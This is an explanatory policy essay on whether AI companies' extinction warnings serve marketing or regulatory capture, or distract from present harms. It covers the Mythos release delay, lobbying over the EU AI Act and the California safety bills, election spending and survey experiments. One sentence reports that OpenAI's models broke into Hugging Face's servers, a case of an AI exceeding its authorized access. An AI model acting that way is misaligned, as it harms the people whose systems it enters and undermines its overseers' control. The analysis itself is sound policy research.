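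A company that tells officials its product is dangerous risks having them believe it and act, even if the warning is meant as advertising. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both off for everyone (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). The reported reasons included fears about cyberattacks, concern about unauthorized access from China, and a warning from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners (Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1 (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic did not choose this interruption,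 so it is not evidence of restraint.

### Whether rivals held back too

Some developers followed OpenAI's 2019 example. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. They gave up little revenue by doing so, because few people were yet paying for such models. Nvidia nevertheless trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, so holding models back did not stop developers from building larger ones.

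In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, copied the cheaper part of Anthropic's approach. It started its own effort to help defenders secure important software, Epoch AI reports, but it sold GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic was still holding Mythos back. This fits the earlier argument that the Race to the Top spreads cheap practices more easily than expensive ones. Tallinn said on Manifold that he had hoped one company's restraint would relieve the pressure on the others. There is no sign that it did, at least in the first two months. Anthropic made access for defenders a lasting arrangement, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

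OpenAI held GPT-2 back for 264 days, about four times as long as the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable 5, but the longer delay almost certainly cost much less. Outsiders could also judge it more easily, because four research organizations studied GPT-2 before its full release, and afterwards anyone could download the model and check whether OpenAI's fears had been reasonable.

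Nobody can download Mythos, so outsiders depend on government testers, Anthropic's partners and the company's own records. Anthropic lets outsiders check some of those records by publishing a hash of each flaw, a short code computed from the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the details have not changed. The code does not prove that the flaw is serious, and Anthropic notes that the dates in its ledger come from its own records. Outsiders cannot check Amodei's claim that the company gave up a lead, because Anthropic never published when it would otherwise have released the model.

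## The 2023 extinction statement and the lobbying that followed

On May 30, 2023, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and executives from Microsoft and Google, but no leader of Meta.

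None of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier. They gave up very little by signing the May statement, because it named no law and contained no demands on the companies. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the statement's organizers wanted to "open up discussion", and asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement out to the European Parliament.

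Altman had been more specific on May 16, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency and agreed that it should be able to revoke licenses. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not think a new agency was necessary. Altman also said new rules should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders without holding back small companies or open-source developers.

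Altman risked little by asking for a licensing bill, because Congress had none ready to pass, though a license that an agency can withdraw would seriously constrain a lab. Companies' actions when lawmakers were close to adopting a binding rule are better evidence of whether they wanted regulation.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act. Under the draft, AI systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or education counted as "high risk", and their providers would have to meet strict rules on transparency and human oversight. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of this category.

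Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page paper. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company opposed an amendment that would have classed any system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment, included an exemption close to what OpenAI had requested, and gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties.

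Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety measures, but objected when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its comments.

The documents are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they first appear. OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the extinction statement and before it released ChatGPT. The high-risk rules also dealt mainly with unfair or careless uses of AI, so someone who feared extinction could sincerely have thought they did not address the main danger. Altman's conduct in May 2023 is harder to defend. He asked the Senate for AI licensing that month, but he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

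The final version of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These rules come closer to addressing the danger the signatories had described than the 2022 draft did. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to meet the duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

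### Two California bills

California came close to adopting a much stricter law in 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe or threatened to. The bill did not require developers to get a license, a requirement Altman had accepted in the U.S. Senate.

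OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that the federal government should deal with such risks. Anthropic asked for amendments, in particular that the state hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards in advance. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. Musk called it a tough decision but said California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it.

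Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal rules, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing, so the defeat of SB 1047 left the company without binding safety rules in its home state. Anthropic's support for the bill would have been stronger evidence of self-restraint without the amendments. Musk's support is somewhat stronger evidence than Anthropic's because the bill would have covered xAI, though it would also have covered his larger rivals.

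In May 2025 Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier. A new administration had taken office in the meantime, and it wanted the United States to develop AI as fast as possible. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have told each set of politicians what it wanted to hear.

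Wiener's second bill, SB 53, required less of developers than SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation but do not have to hire auditors. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. OpenAI had asked him to count companies as compliant if they met European rules or had a safety agreement with the federal government. Trade groups that represent Google and Meta opposed the bill, though Meta called it a positive step once it was law. Musk did not campaign for it as he had for SB 1047.

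Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department have since sued over another state's law, Colorado's AI Act, which concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a version that the privacy group EPIC considers weaker, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Someone can oppose that law and still support rules against catastrophes, but the lawsuit is inconsistent with the view that Musk supports regulation in general.

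### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, supports candidates who want a single, light set of national rules. Its advertisements discuss whatever voters care about and need not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

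About $100 million of the group's money is tied to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, and $25 million came from Greg Brockman and his wife, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president, once wrote to Musk that winning the race would not matter if everyone died. He said he gave the money in a personal capacity, and OpenAI said no outside political group spoke for it, though its policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

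Some OpenAI employees objected to the donation, which they saw as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the couple.

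Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stricter oversight. The company explained that "vast resources" had gone to groups that oppose such efforts (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put the group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

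The two sides clashed in June in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported won seats in November, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Public First's winners included Wiener. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of which group changed more votes.

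### Federal proposals

The federal government spent much of this period trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

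In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would have required developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out the terms. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23.

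The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two much stronger powers in the new bill. The largest developers would have to let a licensed outside organization assess their safety work continuously and see their records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Of the American proposals described here, this comes closest to the license Altman had said an agency should be able to withdraw. Developers would also get some protection, because federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through this procedure, and the developer could demand a hearing.

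In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later it endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for embedded evaluators, but not the whole bill (Reuters, *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, and its employees had spent the summer complaining about Brockman's donation. The company may have become more worried, or it may have seen that some regulation was coming and wanted to influence it.

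The bill originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. That suited OpenAI, which wants only the federal government to regulate AI. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) notes that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that Democrats will control both houses of Congress in January. If OpenAI still supports the audits without the bill's protection from state laws, that will be much better evidence that it wants the audits themselves.

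| Bill | Company or leader | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category | Took effect in 2024 with separate duties for such models |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Same |
| SB 1047 | Musk | Supported | Same |
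| SB 53 | Anthropic | Endorsed | Newsom signed it in 2025 |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Same |
| SB 53 | Google, Meta | Their trade groups opposed it | Same |
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI | Endorsed embedded evaluators | Trahan was rewriting it in late 2026 |

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company can gain a great deal from a rule that keeps out newcomers. From 1938 to 1978, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it admitted no new major carriers. An agency that licensed AI models could also end up keeping out newcomers, especially if it relied on the leading labs to tell it what a safe model looks like.

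Another economist, Bruce Yandle, used American bans on Sunday alcohol sales to explain in 1983 how such rules can win support. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they made money when the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a ban, and the two groups did not have to cooperate.

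Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI a week after the extinction statement, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are the people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government allowed only a few approved companies to sell AI and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic directly of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said hurt start-ups.

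There are signs of the coalition Yandle described. The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo said in September 2026 that large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition. Some people sincerely believe that strict rules would delay cures and weaken the country, and investors like Andreessen profit if lawmakers listen to those people. A coalition of believers and people who stand to profit does not show that a rule is bad, since either group may be right about its effects.

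### What a size threshold does

Compliance can be much harder for a small company to afford than for a large one. Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year for lawyers, tests and auditors. That is 5% of revenue for a firm earning $100 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. The smaller firm may have to raise prices, hire fewer researchers or leave the market. The larger firm might therefore support the rule even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

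If the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the smaller firm pays nothing and the larger one still pays $5 million. That turns the larger firm's advantage over its rival into a slight disadvantage. It still has an advantage over companies just above the line. For a firm with $500 million in revenue, the same $5 million is 1%, or 20 times the larger firm's share.

Most of these proposals had a threshold that protected small companies:

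- SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.
- SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
- The June 2026 draft used the same figure, which Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.
- The EU's extra duties depend on computing power instead of revenue, but few small companies train models that large.
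- Altman wanted to spare small companies but did not give the senators a revenue figure.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require safety plans and yearly audits from any developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Continuous outside assessment would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The firm earning $100 million a year would exceed the first revenue threshold, so it would avoid the audits only if it had spent less than $1 billion. If it had spent $1 billion, complying for three years would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of its AI spending. For a start-up funded by investors, this is a fairer measure of the burden than a share of its small revenue. Developers of any size would also have to publish a report on each model they train with more than 10²⁶ operations.

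The arithmetic is therefore evidence against the simplest version of Andreessen's and Sacks's charge. Amodei made a similar argument when he replied to Sacks, pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

A threshold still allows some kinds of capture. Meta complained that SB 1047 would discourage developers from publishing open models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users and switch the model off, but it loses that control if it publishes the model. A rule that holds developers responsible for later misuse therefore favors companies with closed models, such as Anthropic, even if it exempts every small firm.

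Large companies can also gain from replacing state laws with a weaker federal one. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that differing state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has a point about rules that apply to everyone. If ten states each had a rule that cost $1 million a year to follow, our firm, with $100 million in revenue, would spend 10% of it on compliance. But his argument is much weaker for safety laws like SB 53, which already exempt small firms from the main duties.

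### Whether the industry wanted regulation

Defenders of the companies that warn also reply that most of the industry's political money has gone to opponents of regulation. This is true of the money donors promised, but not of spending on the congressional elections. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, and Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections. Even without the Brockmans' second $25 million, the total is at least $180 million, compared with the $80 million Public First Action had raised. On the congressional elections, however, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

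These totals leave out much larger gifts with less obvious purposes. AI executives have given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and other projects connected with him, according to a Public Citizen analysis cited in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. The donors may have wanted many things from the president besides weak AI rules.

OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, even though OpenAI's leader had asked for licenses and Google's AI chief had signed the extinction statement. If the warnings were mainly a plan to obtain protective regulation, we would expect these companies to support strict rules. Their opposition is therefore evidence against capture by exclusion, but not against capture by dilution, in which a company asks for regulation in general and then works to weaken each particular rule. OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025 fits dilution better.

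Anthropic's record fits the charge that AI companies back regulation to exclude competitors somewhat better, because it did support laws. But both California bills spared most small companies, and its $40 million went to a group that promotes stricter oversight of the whole industry, including Anthropic. Supporting SB 53 was still a small sacrifice for Anthropic, since it already published a safety plan. The legal speed limits Amodei called for in November 2026 would be a much larger one.

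### Which laws the warnings helped to pass

The warnings most plausibly helped to produce SB 53. The organizers of the extinction statement had backed its predecessor, SB 1047. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report in writing SB 53. Researchers and campaigners did most of this work, but the danger was harder for legislators to dismiss as science fiction when the heads of three leading labs had signed a statement about it.

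New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favor of the New York law when the governor signed it. Six months later, the super PAC that Brockman funded helped defeat the law's author. The warnings may also have contributed to the EU's rules on systemic risk, since von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement while negotiators were still working on the text. But ChatGPT's sudden popularity had already forced the negotiators to reconsider general-purpose models, so they might have written similar rules without the statement.

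Executives' warnings probably had less influence on voters in 2026. Americans were angry about data centers and worried by a series of cyberattacks that used AI. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Both the warnings and the later anger contributed to the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not passed by early December.

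## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

According to the distraction claim, talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as when a biased hiring program rejects someone or a company trains a model on an illustrator's pictures without asking. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which executives' warnings may have helped to pass, deal mainly with catastrophes and do little for people harmed in these ways. *Nature* made the distraction claim in an editorial in June 2023, the month after the extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's appeal to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

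### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, known for research on racial and social bias in AI, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how unreliable those systems are. She thinks they want to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her complaint that talk of hypothetical machines and rivalry between states draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies.

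Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to how news outlets decide who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her and adds that people in the industry are believed too readily whether they promise wonders or predict doom, because both claims make the technology sound immensely powerful. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

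The critics can make their case without assuming that the executives are lying. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wrote in Undark in 2023 that most signatories of the extinction statement were probably sincere, but that a far-off threat costs companies much less to address than a present one. Correcting errors and bias takes staff and money. Calo expected action against extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He also called doomsaying "great marketing" because it makes businesses afraid of being left behind and governments afraid of losing to China. His prediction about cost looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a dangerous model.

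Other critics emphasize the harm AI does when it works as intended. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about AI escaping human control helps people avoid thinking about systems already under that control, such as Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing of that September's warnings suspicious because opposition to data centers and AI in classrooms was growing.

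### Four separate claims

"Distraction" can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that the media cover them less, that funders pay for less research on them, or that lawmakers spend less time on them. Any of these could be true without the others. Researchers can test the effect on public worry fairly easily with an experiment. To test the other effects, they need records of news coverage, grants and legislation, and an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

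Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, including 8 on present harms. After a wave of warnings, it spends 30 hours on AI, including 12 on present harms. The committee now spends 4 more hours on present harms, even though their share of its time on AI has fallen from 80% to 40%. But perhaps ChatGPT alone would have led the committee to spend 20 hours on AI. If 80% of that time had gone to present harms, they would have received 16 hours, so the warnings reduced the time spent on them by 4 hours. Someone who knows only the hours before and after the warnings cannot tell whether the warnings increased or reduced the time spent on present harms.

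### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

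Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

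The existential headlines had an effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of present harms. They mostly did not:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
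|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Because three or four p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance even if all the effects were zero, they adjusted the values upwards.

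The only result that favors the critics comes from the second study, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42, about 5% of the length of the scale. The fall narrowly misses significance after adjustment, and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among Americans. But half the participants in the second study were British and the third study included no Britons, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain.

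Participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

### What the experiment leaves open

Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for several years. They could also rate both bias and extinction highly, whereas editors and ministers have to choose which issues get their limited space and time. The control group read nothing, so the rise in concern about present harms in the first study may have come simply from reading about AI.

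Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI regulation and how powerful people think AI is, but their main article gives no results for either. It does not show, then, whether warnings build support for regulation or make AI companies' products seem more impressive.

Some readers have overstated what the experiment shows. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 forum post, concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. This is the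 better reading because the experiment did not study institutions.

Later polls also show that the public can worry about both kinds of harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The data scientist David Shor, quoted in The Nation, found that 64% of voters thought AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. The polls cannot show how worried people would have been about jobs if nobody had mentioned extinction.

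### News coverage and searches

Research on the media is less conclusive. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often raises existential themes, but this does not show which stories that coverage replaced. An article about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software, or one unrelated to AI.

Search data suggest that the warnings did not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm thus drew people to the subject of regulation after more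 than two years of warnings about extinction had not.

The same researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Some of the researchers work for campaign organizations that want the public to demand regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which message worked. If their results are right, warning of extinction is a poor way to distract the public, and it may also be a poor way to get the public to prevent extinction.

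These findings predate September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off a much larger wave of coverage. Prospect gives good examples of uncritical reporting from those weeks, but examples cannot show that present harms received less coverage. To test that, researchers would need to count stories about labor, privacy, copyright and bias before, during and after the wave.

### Research money and lawmakers' time

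Critics have long complained that research on existential risk takes money and talent from work on present harms. As Bristow and colleagues describe the complaint, people worried about extinction have been better organized and better at recruiting college students and getting sympathizers into influential positions. Some of the people accused dispute that this imbalance exists.

Funding for work on present harms continued after the warnings of spring 2023. In August of that year the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Some of the money for research on existential risk would also never have gone to research on bias. Tallinn, for example, gives because he fears a catastrophe, and without that fear he might have funded something unrelated to AI. The complaint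 is more plausible about researchers than about money, because a graduate student who chooses to study how to control future systems is no longer available to study discrimination by existing ones.

Policymakers also kept addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes. The British summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics, since three of its four discussions of risks were related to catastrophe. The organizers argued that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

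Companies can weaken protections against present harms by opposing them directly. Colorado, for example, replaced its law against discrimination by AI with an arguably weaker one. xAI and the US Justice Department, which sued over the original law, were not asking the state to work on extinction instead.

Warnings of extinction may also change which solutions lawmakers consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, Marc Andreessen and Gebru's DAIR. It argues that people who fear extinction tend to favor centralized control by experts, which leaves less room for democratic debate, while enthusiasts like Andreessen reject regulation. It also criticizes some scholars of present harms for treating those harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. The study interprets one text from each group, so it shows how a story could narrow lawmakers'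 choices but not whether any legislature followed it.

### Whether warnings sell AI

The critics' case combines distraction with advertising, the charge that OpenAI faced over GPT-2 and Anthropic over Mythos. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the combined argument in two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

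- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from those harms.

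Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than the warnings do. ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed gave people more reason to worry. Investment and worry would then rise together even if the warnings persuaded nobody to invest. The dates support this explanation, since Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, before the pause letter and the extinction statement.

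ChatGPT may explain most of the increase, though the warnings may have made a smaller contribution. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a prediction that AI will transform or endanger civilization at some unspecified date can keep investors interested for years because nobody can yet check it. The theory is based on statements by AI leaders, and the paper does not test what influenced investors. The theory has also become somewhat less convincing now that outsiders can examine some predicted abilities, such as finding flaws in widely used software.

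Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings can make people think AI is more capable in at least one respect, which gives the critics some support. But people who think a product could cause a disaster don't necessarily want to buy it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that bleak warnings appeal to investors, by implying that only a few companies can build AI safely, but frighten consumers. The article cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

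Even the warnings' effect on investors is uncertain. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026, though she still expects the same people to profit from AI and from efforts to make it safe. If the warnings did lower share prices, investors may have been reacting to the executives' calls for slower development, which would reduce sales. A warning without such a call could still raise share prices.

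The other three effects are also in doubt. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives greatly influenced policy while playing down their products' risks, so AI executives probably owe their prominence to money and power. That is a good answer to the charge that talk of extinction made them prominent, but Bender could reply that it adds to their authority. The charge about self-regulation has become harder to sustain, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that frightening the public would be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation, since frightened people may demand more of it.

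One of these researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The researchers nevertheless concede that talk of extinction could cause some distraction, especially if it is abstract and plays down current harms. They also give an example of a real trade-off. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up the data that models learn from, while someone worried about extinction may think this would not help prevent it.

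### Whose warnings people believe

Executives' warnings could affect support for regulation in opposite ways. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey analysis, found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some kinds of it. Those who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation. A warning might therefore increase support for regulation by making people afraid, but reduce it if the warning also made the company look responsible. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that changing someone's fear or trust would change their support for regulation.

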